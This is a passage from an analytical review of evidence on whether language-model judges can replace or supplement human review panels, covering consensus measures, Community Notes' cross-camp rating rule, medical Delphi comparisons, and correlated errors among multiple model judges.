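This score gives more weight to items on which people agree. On a five-point scale where all scores are equally common, an item rated 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, one rated 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67, and one rated 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of 0. This weighting is sensible if disagreement is mostly noise. But it would leave out an unusual book that splits a prize jury, which is the case the jury cares about most.

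He and colleagues recommend that people keep reviewing contested items. That advice is hard to follow in a selection process, because nobody knows a submission is contested until several people have rated it. An organisation that sends each submission to one person and one model would see when the two disagree, but not whether other people would have disagreed too.

### What a pass does not justify

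Passing this test supports giving a model one seat on a panel, but not every seat. In the noise example, one person's rating correlates with true quality at 0.50, and the average of three people's ratings correlates at 0.71. A model as noisy as a person could replace one of the three without lowering the correlation, as long as its errors were independent of the other two people's. If the model took all three seats and gave the same rating each time, the correlation would drop to 0.50.

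Passing also doesn't prove that the model is right, because both tests compare it with people and can't detect mistakes that it shares with them. If reviewers overrate papers from famous universities and the model does too, their agreement will count in the model's favour. Calderon and colleagues also warn that someone could make a model look good by comparing it with weak raters. Anyone who reports a pass should therefore say who the raters were and how well they agreed with each other.

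A model can also fit the panel as a whole but not some of its members. Omar and colleagues studied how people of different ages, races, genders and levels of education rated the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed when raters were drawn from the whole group. When the test was run separately for each of 13 demographic groups, only one model passed every time, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. On a funding panel, the smaller group might be the only two people who know a particular method. Omar and colleagues recommend testing each group separately where this matters, but that requires at least three ratings per submission from every group, which few panels could provide.

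Organisations that choose only a few winners should be especially careful, because the tests give every submission equal weight. Suppose a jury tests a model on 100 books, of which only five have any chance of winning. If the model misjudges all five, its share in the Alternative Annotator Test falls by at most five percentage points, a quarter of the margin for experts. The jury would need to test the model on many strong books, which may take years of prizes to collect.

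These tests cover only the ratings that people give separately. A model could pass either test and still miss what a panel learns in discussion, such as the missing documents that caused the 2019 Marie Curie proposal to fail.

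## Whether models capture a panel's consensus or only its average

A panel whose four members all rate a proposal 3 out of 5 has the same average as one whose members give it 1, 1, 5 and 5, but only the first panel agrees. When the divided panel meets, it may settle on 1, 3 or 5, or fail to agree, and we can't tell which from the average.

### What training aims at

A developer who trains a model on past ratings has to choose how to penalize wrong predictions, and this choice determines what the model learns to predict.

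Squared error is the sum of the squared distances between the prediction and each rating, and the mean minimizes it. Suppose three reviewers give a paper 1, 5 and 5. Predicting their mean, 3.67, gives a squared error of 10.7, while predicting 5 gives 16. Absolute error is the sum of the plain distances, and the median minimizes it. For the same paper, predicting the median, 5, gives an absolute error of 4, while predicting 3.67 gives 5.3. When the ratings are 1, 1, 5 and 5, every prediction from 1 to 5 gives the same absolute error.

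Log loss instead requires the model to give a probability for each possible score. The penalty for each rating is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to that rating. On the panel that split between 1 and 5, a model that gives each of those scores a probability of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all five scores has a penalty of 1.61, and one that puts 0.9 on a score of 3 and 0.025 on each of the others has a penalty of 3.69. The model that reproduces the whole spread of ratings gets the lowest penalty, so log loss is the only one of the three that rewards a model for predicting a split.

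A model trained only on separate ratings does not learn to predict the result of a discussion, whichever of these penalties is used. Even a perfect prediction of the separate ratings for the 2019 Marie Curie proposal would not have shown that the panel would settle on 55.

A funder that keeps its panels' agreed scores could train a model on those instead. The model could then learn, for example, that proposals with missing documents lose points in the meeting, but it could not predict a drop caused by one panel member knowing of a failed experiment that the proposal doesn't mention.

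Most model judges have not been trained on panel ratings, so only a comparison with real panels can show what their scores resemble. Earlier work on simulated survey respondents gives some reason to doubt that model judges reproduce the spread of a panel's ratings. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, cites studies in which models' answers had the same average as people's but varied much less.

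### A rule that looks for agreement across camps

An organisation can also take agreement into account when it combines ratings. The social network X does this in Community Notes, where volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

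Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the equation at the core of the system, which predicts the rating that user u gives to note n:

r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is how generous this user is compared with others.
- i_n is the note's own appeal, which serves as its helpfulness score.
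- f_u and f_n describe the viewpoints of the user and the note, and their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.

The first three terms are almost the same as in the Swiss National Science Foundation's correction for harsh reviewers. The main difference is the fourth term, which can attribute a camp's enthusiasm for a note to the camp's viewpoint instead of the note's quality. The system infers which camp a user belongs to from the user's past ratings.

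Suppose 80 raters belong to one camp (f_u = 1) and 20 to the other (f_u = −1). A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and μ + i_u is 0.4 for everyone. Everyone in the large camp finds note A helpful, and nobody in the small camp does. Note B appeals to 70% of each camp. A has the higher average, 0.80 against 0.70, but B has the higher helpfulness score, because the equation fits A's ratings with i_n = 0.1 and f_n = 0.5, and B's with i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0. With the threshold at 0.25, X would show only B. A would stay below the threshold as long as the small camp rejected it, however many members the large camp had.

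This rule doesn't measure disagreement directly. If two equally large camps rate one item 3, 3, 3 and 3 and another 1, 1, 5 and 5, both items get the same i_n, and only f_n reflects the split. The rule works as a test of agreement because its threshold is high enough that a note needs approval from both camps.

Some evidence suggests that the algorithm behind Community Notes, originally called Birdwatch, picks better notes than an average does. In a survey experiment reported in *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the notes the algorithm selected did better on the main measures than those with the highest overall average rating. On the live site, people who saw the selected notes were also less likely to share the posts they were attached to.

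But when a note needs agreement across camps to appear, a correct note that one camp dislikes will stay hidden. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that Community Notes failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims about the US midterm elections that the company NewsGuard examined, though that figure alone can't show how many notes were missing because the camps disagreed and how many because nobody wrote them in time. A funder that used such a rule would turn down every proposal that one school of thought admired and another rejected. Some of these might be the most original in the pool, so a funder deciding whether to reward agreement is also deciding what to fund.

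Most selection panels couldn't use the equation because it needs many ratings from each person to identify the camps, and a reviewer at a conference like ICLR rates about four papers.

### Models write and people rate

Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose that people and models both write notes but only people rate them. They argue that the public trusts the system because of who rates the notes, regardless of who wrote them. Models would add speed and volume, and the human ratings would also be used to train better models.

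Their method is a rare attempt to train a model for cross-camp agreement. Li and colleagues suggest predicting how several kinds of user would rate a note and calculating i_n from these simulated ratings, rather than predicting the note's final score directly. A funder could similarly predict the ratings of, say, a theorist, an experimentalist and a clinician. These predictions would show where the reviewers were likely to disagree, which a single score can't show.

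They also warn that a model trained to get high ratings may learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, or so bland that nobody objects to them, and that too many model-written notes could overwhelm the volunteers who rate them.

X has since put the proposal into practice. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), AI writers supported 86% growth in the number of notes that raters found helpful and X showed widely. People still rate every note. DiResta (2026), who built her own AI note writer, points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. The volunteers' ratings are therefore the main outside check on them.

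In the field test in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13.1% of model-written notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.0% of human ones. The model submitted its notes later, so they received fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises. The model still had a higher success rate than 84.7% of individual human writers, probably because a few skilled people write a large share of the successful human notes.

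Replacing the raters would be riskier. In *GitSearch* (2026), a GPT-5.2 judge's scores for 300 notes correlated at 0.449 with people's helpfulness ratings. Without a held-out human baseline, nobody can tell whether another person's scores would correlate better. The correlation also doesn't test whether the judge can predict agreement between camps, which is what the system needs from its raters.

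Expert panels can divide the work in the same way. In *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, an AI system rewrote 28 statements about RNA-based medicines that had fallen short of consensus in a Delphi study. After one round of revision, 24 of them reached consensus, nearly as good a result as human revisers achieved. This is useful if the new wording removed a misunderstanding, but less so if it made the statement too vague for anyone to object to. A panel that works this way should check that the revised statements are still specific enough to dispute.

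### Matching published recommendations

Medical consensus studies offer a more direct test of whether models track what panels agree on, because they publish the level of agreement on many statements. In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, a Google study, Speed and Metwally (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro questions that experts had already settled in six published sources on subjects such as insomnia, concussion and high blood pressure. They told it to use only public evidence that predated each source.

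For this test, the paper's discussion reports 84% agreement in direction on 32 items, but its abstract and results section report full agreement on 38 of 40 items (95%). Its appendix lists 53 items.

Both percentages are less impressive than they sound, because the experts endorsed 52 of the 53 items in the appendix and were divided on the other. Gemini agreed with 50 of those 52 and gave a neutral answer on the divided one, so it matched the direction of the experts' view on 51 items. A program that always answered "agree" would have matched it on 52.

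Gemini's ratings do contain some information that such a program couldn't supply. On the 20 insomnia items, its ratings matched the strength of the consensus exactly. It gave a 5 to every statement that at least 90% of the experts had endorsed, a 4 to every statement with 75% to 89% support, and a 3 to the one with less. It did less well on shoulder pain, where all 12 statements had at least 90% support but its ratings ranged from 2 to 5.

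Speed and Metwally then put the insomnia questions to six new experts, and Gemini answered them again with newer evidence. Its answer fell on the same side as the panel's majority on 19 of 20 items. The exception was a newer class of sleeping pill, the only item on which the experts' ratings were clearly divided. The experts worried about the lack of long-term data, but this time Gemini endorsed the drugs without reservation.

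The explanations differed too. The experts' explanations drew on experience with patients and on what was practical, while Gemini's drew on neither. In a later part of the study, on endurance training, Gemini also chose "neutral" or "unsure" much less often than the experts usually did. A model that rarely chooses these answers will have trouble showing when a panel is unsure.

### The St. Gallen breast cancer panel

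The St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Conference asks specialists to vote on treatment questions where the evidence is unclear, so a model can't do well by agreeing with everything. In *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda (2026) gave 81 multiple-choice questions from the 2025 conference to Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 61 and 69 experts had voted on each question.

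The models chose the panel's most popular answer 54% to 64% of the time, compared with 29.8% for random guessing. On questions with only two options, they did so 65% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance.

Oseledchyk and colleagues measured the strength of the panel's consensus on a scale from 0 to 100:

strength = 100 × (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Consensus strength is 100 × (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), where P is the share of experts who chose the most popular answer and k is the number of options. If 70% of the experts choose the same one of four options, the strength is 100 × (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60. The models' agreement with the panel stayed below 50% where consensus was weak and reached 75% to 100% where the panel was nearly unanimous. Each extra point of strength multiplied the odds of a model matching the panel by 1.04, so a difference of 50 points multiplied them by about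 seven.

Oseledchyk and colleagues conclude that the models mainly amplify the prevailing evidence and have significant limitations when the evidence is ambiguous. But panel members would show the same pattern. A member picked at random has a 40% chance of having chosen the most popular of four answers if that answer got 40% of the votes, and a 95% chance if it got 95%. A model that voted exactly like an ordinary member would therefore also seem to fail on the questions that divided the panel. A fair test would compare how often each model chose the most popular answer with that answer's average share of the votes over the same questions, and the published votes make that possible.

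One of the researchers, a breast cancer oncologist, also reviewed the 40 questions on which no more than two of the models matched the panel. He attributed 18 to gaps in knowledge or poor reasoning, 14 to defensible differences of opinion, and eight to insights consistent with the evidence. On seven questions, no model mentioned a large trial relevant to the answer. He knew which answers came from the models, so his judgment may not be neutral, but omitting the trial was clearly an error.

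The study is good evidence that models tend to choose the answer most experts prefer. It doesn't test whether they can detect when a panel is divided, because each model had to choose a single answer. But its prompts also asked for a confidence level, and comparing that with P would show whether the models report lower confidence where the experts are split.

### Endorsed and contested items in spinal surgery

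*Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* (İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. In an earlier Delphi study, 77 surgeons had decided what research on this kind of surgery should always report. Of the 166 items with published results, 82 had strong support, 16 had moderate support and 68 did not reach consensus. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

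The models' ratings roughly tracked the percentage of surgeons who endorsed each item (Spearman correlations of 0.57 to 0.71). But 81% to 96% of each model's answers were a 4 or a 5. All three models endorsed 31 items that fewer than half of the surgeons had supported, such as reporting which forceps the surgeon used (30% support). Only one item had the support of at least 85% of the surgeons but not of all three models.

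A stricter cutoff solves part of the problem. When İyigün and colleagues counted only a 5 as strong support and treated a 4 as moderate, Gemini's weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, rose from 0.15 to 0.50, and GPT-5.2's rose from 0.08 to 0.31. The researchers warn against using these figures to rank the models, since the order changes with the cutoff. The wording of the request also mattered. On a sample of 40 items, asking for a single digit and telling the models not to decline reduced GPT-5.2's share of 4s and 5s from 95% to 65% but hardly changed Claude's.

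Claude and Gemini gave the top rating to all 14 surgical complications, including two that only 42% and 48% of the surgeons had endorsed, so no cutoff could have separated those two from the rest.

These results are worse for the models than they may look, because the models didn't have to predict the average and the spread separately. When the panel's result is a percentage in favour, predicting it correctly also gives how divided the panel was, since 50% means an even split and 95% means near-unanimity. On a five-point scale, an average of 3 could mean either that the panel agreed or that it was split, so a model would need to predict the spread as well as the average.

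### Five runs of one model

In *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* (Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues, 2026), models seemed to reach consensus more often than people. The researchers repeated a Delphi study in which 24 experts had answered 180 questions about the role of AI in pathology by 2030, on scales from 1 to 7. The experts had reached consensus on 141 of them. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 each question five times, at three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At the lowest temperature, Llama 3 reached consensus on all 180 questions, including the 39 on which the experts had not.

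Consensus here meant that five answers from the same model were close together. At the lowest temperature, a model nearly always gives the same answer, so its five answers amount to one opinion. Pantanowitz and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement reflects a model's internal consistency and is not evidence that its answers are right.

The models often agreed on answers that differed from the experts'. At the lowest temperature, Llama 3's ratings differed significantly from the experts' on 46.1% of the questions, and it was often more optimistic about AI. Fewer differences were significant at higher temperatures, which Pantanowitz and colleagues see as an improvement. But more random answers also make a real difference harder to detect, especially with only five answers. GPT-4o's median equaled the experts' on 46.1% of the questions at the lowest temperature and 46.7% at the middle one,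 so its typical answer got no closer to theirs.

For a journal or funder, the 39 contested questions are the important ones. A panel's disagreement shows that a question is open, and five matching answers from a model would hide that.

### Replaying 100 discussions

The St. Gallen and spinal surgery studies asked models for an opinion and compared it with the panel's result. Shao went further and had a group of models hold the discussion itself.

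The human discussions came from DeliData, a public collection of text chats in which small groups solve a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. Each group sees four cards, each showing a letter or a number, and a rule such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". The group must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The right answer is the vowels and the odd numbers, and most people get it wrong at first. Everyone records an answer before and after the group discusses the puzzle.

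Shao replayed 100 of these discussions with DeepSeek V4 Flash, using one copy of the model for each person. Each copy started from that person's first answer, because the model on its own solves the puzzle far better than people do. The copies then discussed the puzzle, either in an ordinary chat mode or in a mode that reasons at length before answering.

How often the human groups reached full agreement depends on how one counts the people who never posted a message, about a fifth of the total. Shao therefore also looked at the 45 groups in which everybody took part. The people in these groups all ended with the same answer 51.1% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the chat copies and 95.6% for the reasoning copies, so the models over-agreed by 34 and 44 percentage points. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the first results, but a second method, which used the answers people had submitted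 in 98 groups, gave almost identical gaps.

The models' agreement was also a poor sign that they were right. Shao ran the puzzle again with the letters and numbers replaced by words such as "maple" and "lantern", so the models couldn't rely on having memorized the famous answer.

| Share of all 100 groups | All agreed on the right answer | All agreed on a wrong answer | Did not all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
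| People, original puzzle | 11.0% | 13.0% | 76.0% |
| Chat mode, original puzzle | 54.0% | 32.0% | 14.0% |
| Reasoning mode, original puzzle | 84.0% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| Chat mode, reworded puzzle | 36.7% | 43.3% | 20.0% |
| Reasoning mode, reworded puzzle | 24.7% | 74.0% | 1.3% |

The row for people overstates their disagreement because it uses the last recorded answer of those who never posted, a problem the models' rows don't have. In reasoning mode, nearly every group of models agreed on the reworded puzzle, but three-quarters of the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

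Another test suggests that the chat copies were changing their answers to match each other. When Shao kept the copies from reading each other's messages, all the copies in a group agreed only 31% of the time. When they could read the messages, they all agreed 87% of the time, and the share of groups that agreed on a wrong answer rose from 4.7% to 32%. The reasoning copies agreed 91% of the time even without seeing messages, probably because each solved the familiar puzzle by itself and dropped the answer it was supposed to start from.

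Unlike a logic puzzle, a grant proposal usually has no right answer. Shao also replayed five classroom discussions, with 20 students in total, about the ethics of using AI in hiring. The models changed their positions less than the students did and agreed too little. That sample is far too small to settle anything, but because the error might go the other way on matters of opinion, nobody can simply subtract 34 points from a simulated panel's level of agreement.

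The replay shows that this model is bad at acting out a discussion. A model might still be good at predicting how a discussion will end, just as a person can forecast an election without imitating the voters, but Shao didn't ask for such predictions.

### Whether the models had seen the answers

A model trained on a panel's consensus statement can match the panel by reproducing that statement. This would make it look much better at predicting consensus than it will be on new submissions, which have no consensus statement in its training data.

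Speed and Metwally's comparison with published sources is the most exposed to this problem. The sources appeared between 2012 and 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in 2025. Telling a model to use only older evidence limits what it looks up and cites but can't remove what it has already learned. The perfect match on insomnia could reflect either good judgment or memory. Memory would also explain why the answer about sleeping pills differed when the new panel met, although the newer evidence might explain it too.

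Pantanowitz and colleagues concede that their models may have had access to the original pathology study, which was free to read online. If so, memory didn't help much, given how often the answers differed.

İyigün and colleagues tested the models for exposure to the spinal surgery study by asking them about it. None could give the study's publication details or reliably state the level of support for particular items. GPT-5.2 correctly gave 92% as the share of surgeons who had endorsed one item, but it gave the same figure for an item the researchers had invented. The test makes word-for-word memorization unlikely, but it can't rule out that a model absorbed the panel's conclusions without retaining their source.

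The St. Gallen study is the best protected against models having already seen the answers, because the detailed votes were published only after the models had answered. The models could search the web, and some cited guidelines newer than the cutoff they had been told to respect, but none mentioned the 2025 conference. The models matched the panel on 59% of these questions, far below Gemini's 95% on published recommendations. The gap may exist because the models hadn't seen the answers, but it may also exist because the St. Gallen questions were harder by design and agreeing with everything didn't help.

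Even if a model has never seen a medical panel's votes, it can often predict the experts' views, because they write many of the papers and earlier guidelines that models learn from. A panel that judges a new proposal has published nothing about it. Results from guideline panels are therefore likely to overstate how well models would match panels at journals and funders.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

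None of these studies compared a model's predictions with both the reviewers' separate ratings and the result of their discussion, on material the model could not have seen. A funder could make this comparison during a normal funding round at little extra cost.

The proposals would be new and confidential, and the model would run on the funder's own computers without web access. Every panel member who reads a proposal would rate it privately before the meeting and again afterwards, and the panel would record its agreed score. The EU and NIH procedures already collect much of this information. The second private rating matters because a member may accept a group score without changing their mind.

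Before the meeting, the model would predict the distribution of the first ratings, the distribution of the second ratings, and the agreed score. The panel would not see these predictions. The funder could judge the two predicted distributions by log loss and the predicted score by squared error.

The most informative number would be the shift:

shift = agreed score − average of the first ratings

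For the 2019 Marie Curie proposal, the shift was 55 − 89.8 = −34.8. A model that captures consensus will predict a large fall for proposals like this one, while a model that captures only the average will predict shifts unrelated to the real ones, however well it predicts the ratings.

The funder would need to compare the model's predictions with simpler ones. The simplest prediction of the agreed score is the average of the first ratings, which is often close. For the spread, it is the typical spread in earlier rounds. The funder could also ask one expert from outside the panel to read each proposal and make the same predictions. Sending some proposals to two separate panels, as NeurIPS did with papers, would show how predictable the result of a discussion is. If two panels often move the same proposal in different directions, no model could predict the shift well.

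The experiment would have to be large, because big shifts are rare. If one proposal in 50 moves by more than 20 points, a round of 1,000 contains only about 20 such proposals.

Oseledchyk and colleagues propose a different trial, in which only some experts see an AI-written summary of the evidence before they vote. It would measure whether the summary changes the spread of the votes. The result would be worth knowing, but a funder should run this trial separately, because a panel that has read a model's view may move towards it and make the model's predictions look better than they are.

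If a model predicts reviewers' first ratings but not how discussion shifts them, a funder might use it in place of some of the separate reviews, but the panel would still have to meet. If the model also predicts the spread of the first ratings, the funder could give the longest discussions to the proposals most likely to divide the panel. Skipping a discussion would be justified only if the model predicts the shifts as well, and only for proposals where it predicts no shift.

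## Whether several models together make a panel

An organisation could combine the votes of several models, much as it combines those of several experts. The classic argument for this is a 1785 theorem by the French mathematician Condorcet about judges who vote on a question with a right and a wrong answer. If each judge is right more often than not and the judges make mistakes independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as more judges join, approaching certainty.

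Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time and the judges make mistakes independently. A majority vote is then right 78% of the time with three judges, 90% with nine, and 98% with 25. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of nine is right just 27% of the time. And if nine judges who are each right 70% of the time always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also right 70% of the time, no better than a single judge.

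### Effective votes

Most real judges share some of their mistakes. The effective number of votes is how many independent judges would carry the same information as a set of judges who share errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

Here k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Averaging n independent errors cuts their variance to 1/n of the original, while averaging k correlated errors cuts it only to (1 + (k − 1) × c) / k. The effective number of votes is the n that makes these two fractions equal.

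*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured c for nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the main task, the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the total cannot exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Five of the nine models already gave 1.96 votes on average.

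When two judges are each wrong on 32% of items, a correlation of 0.391 between their errors nearly doubles the share of items on which both are wrong, from about 10% if their errors were independent to about 19%.

### Nine models on four tasks

Three of Kohli's four tasks tested language inference. In two of them, the models read a pair of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations for a situation. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as right. In the fourth task, the models picked the better of two AI responses. Each task had 1,000 items.

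| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine models | Best single model | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| AI responses (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel performed about as well as its best member on one task and worse on the other three. On MNLI, all nine models got the same 51 items wrong, whereas we would expect fewer than one such item if the judges had the same error rates but erred independently.

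Some of these items are ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer may be one that many people also gave. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the shared errors. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels from the human answers, and those panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. The comparison favours people, since their own majority determined which answers were right.

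Models from different companies still made correlated errors, at about 0.39, compared with 0.44 for models from the same company. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made the panel slightly worse, with 1.94 effective votes on MNLI and a panel accuracy of 69.2%.

Cleverer ways of counting the votes hardly helped either. Kohli tried three:

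- The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's typical mistakes from the pattern of votes, without knowing the right answers. It lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI to 89.5%.
- Giving more accurate judges more weight raised accuracy on MNLI by 0.2 points and made no difference on the other tasks.
- Giving less weight to judges with similar errors raised accuracy on RewardBench to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI to 86.2%.

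No method can recover the right answer from the votes alone when all the judges have made the same mistake.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different companies beat a single large judge across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. This is compatible with Kohli's result, because a panel can beat one particular large model without beating the best model for the task. Finding the best model also requires items with known answers. Without them, picking one of Kohli's nine models at random would have given the right answer on 67.5% of the MNLI items on average, compared with 72.0% for the panel.

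These tasks involve short texts and usually have an accepted answer, unlike choosing papers or grant proposals. The 2.18 figure is therefore not an estimate of how many votes nine models would be worth to a journal.

### Thirty-two models and the spread of opinion

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the three inference tasks with 32 models, which were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes by Kohli's measure. But that measure counts right and wrong answers, and a panel might also be good for showing how people's opinions divide. They therefore also asked how many randomly chosen people would reproduce the spread of the 100 human labels as accurately as the 32 models did.

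On MNLI, one random person's label differs from the full spread of labels by an average squared error of 0.454, and for n people the error is 0.454 / n. The models' votes had an error of 0.197, so they matched the full spread as well as 0.454 / 0.197 = 2.3 people would. On the other two tasks, they did as well as 3.8 and 3.4 people. In a separate test, 32 models judging whether online comments were toxic did only as well as 1.5 people.

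In all four tests, four randomly chosen people would therefore have shown the division of opinion better than 32 models did. Disagreement among models weakly predicts disagreement among people, with a correlation of 0.30 in Kohli's study. A journal can't rely on several models to predict whether a paper will split its reviewers.

### Models as conference reviewers

Baumann and colleagues provide evidence closer to editorial selection. They had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. The two models' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. Two human reviewers of the same papers correlated at only 0.14, so a model's score predicted a reviewer's score about as well as another reviewer's score did.

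The more important question is why the two models agreed so much. Suppose models and reviewers agree only because they all see the same quality in the papers. The correlation between the models should then equal the product of their separate correlations with reviewers (0.26 for GPT-5.1 and 0.12 for Claude), divided by the correlation between reviewers:

0.26 × 0.12 / 0.14 = 0.22

The actual figure was 0.49, so about half of the models' agreement seems to come from something that reviewers don't share. It could be a bias the models have in common, or a real merit that reviewers overlook. With only 60 papers, this is a rough estimate.

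Adding a second model could even make the score a worse guide to what reviewers think. An equally weighted average of the two models' scores would correlate with a reviewer's score at about 0.22, which is lower than the correlation for GPT-5.1 alone.

The AI models' written reviews were also more alike than the human reviews. Baumann and colleagues turned each review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, and measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. In the sections on weaknesses and questions, two human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.84 for two AI reviews. The models reused stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases in a sample of human reviews appeared in under 1%.

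Some of this similarity arises because the experiment gave both models the same instructions. Among the actual ICLR reviews, where people presumably used various models and prompts, AI-generated reviews of different papers were only slightly more alike than other reviews (0.486 against 0.467). Two reviews can also use similar language to make different points.

Kim and colleagues avoided this last problem in their study of *Nature*-family papers by comparing individual criticisms. They paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another. When both reviewers were models, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% when both were people. The models' reviews were shorter, which raises their percentage because fewer criticisms produce fewer mismatched pairs. But length explains little of the gap, since only about 6% of the pairs would have matched if two models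 with about four criticisms each had overlapped as much as two people do.

### What averaging removes

A model's score can be split into three parts: one shared with people's scores, one shared only with other models' scores, and one unique to that model. Averaging several models' scores removes most of the unique part but leaves the second part untouched, so the average moves towards what the models have in common. If that differs from what people have in common, adding more models won't remove the difference.

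Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues tested this in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), using 1,182 AI answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models rated each answer on three criteria: whether it met the requirements of the question (task quality), whether its language sounded natural, and whether it contained unsupported claims. Task quality is the easiest of the three to check.

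They treat each judge's scores as a vector and measure the angles between vectors. The table instead gives the cosine of each angle, which is the ordinary correlation. The last three columns use the held-out human baseline, with the average of two people's scores as the target.

| Criterion | Two models | Two people | A model and a person | One model, baseline | Five models averaged, baseline | One person, baseline |
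|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Natural language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Unsupported claims | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

On the last two criteria, the models' scores agreed with each other as much as people's scores did, but they agreed much less with people's scores. Someone who saw only the agreement among the models would have thought them as reliable as human raters. Averaging the models' scores helped on every criterion. On task quality, two models were enough to beat one person, but on the other criteria five models still fell short of one person.

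Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would fall just short of one person on those two criteria. That is probably too pessimistic, because they assume each added model improves the result only about 0.6 times as much as the one before, and the gains from averaging usually shrink more slowly. Fitting the standard formula for averages to their figures gives limits of about 0.44 and 0.47, slightly above one person's results.

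By the same formula, however, the average of five people's scores would do far better, reaching about 0.62 on both criteria, because averaging moves the score towards what people share. Five models might therefore substitute for one human rater on these criteria, but not for five.

### One model asked many times

*Are LLMs better expert judges?* treats repeated runs of a single model as an expert panel, as did the pathology study that asked each model every question five times. Eleven such panels, one for each model, judged whether questions in a psychological test were relevant to what the test measures. In several panels the runs agreed with each other almost perfectly, and those panels were better than panels of students and academics at spotting irrelevant questions that the researchers had planted.

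The planted questions are evidence of accuracy, although they were fairly easy to spot because they were far from the test's subject. Agreement among the runs is not evidence of accuracy, because the runs share most of their errors. If those errors correlate at 0.95, ten runs are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.95) = 1.05 independent votes. An organisation that reports ten runs as ten experts therefore greatly overstates its evidence.

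### What several models are still good for

A small group of models is useful when nobody knows which one judges best, because it limits the damage from choosing a bad one. It can also reduce the effect of a model's preference for its own output, as Verga and colleagues found with their mixed panel. This matters more to publishers now that many authors write with the same models that might judge their work. Three to five models should provide most of the benefit.

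An organisation with past decisions to test against can build a better panel by choosing its members carefully. In the 32-model study, Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two of them with weaker models that made different mistakes. The best replacements raised accuracy by up to 2.7 percentage points. They chose the replacements using the same items on which they measured the improvement, so the gain would probably be smaller on new items.

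Several models also find more problems in a paper than one does. In Kim and colleagues' study, one model made 27% of the points a human reviewer raised, and three together made 46%. If the models had found points independently, three would have made about 61%. An author who wants criticism before submitting may find the extra reviews worth having, even though many of their points repeat.

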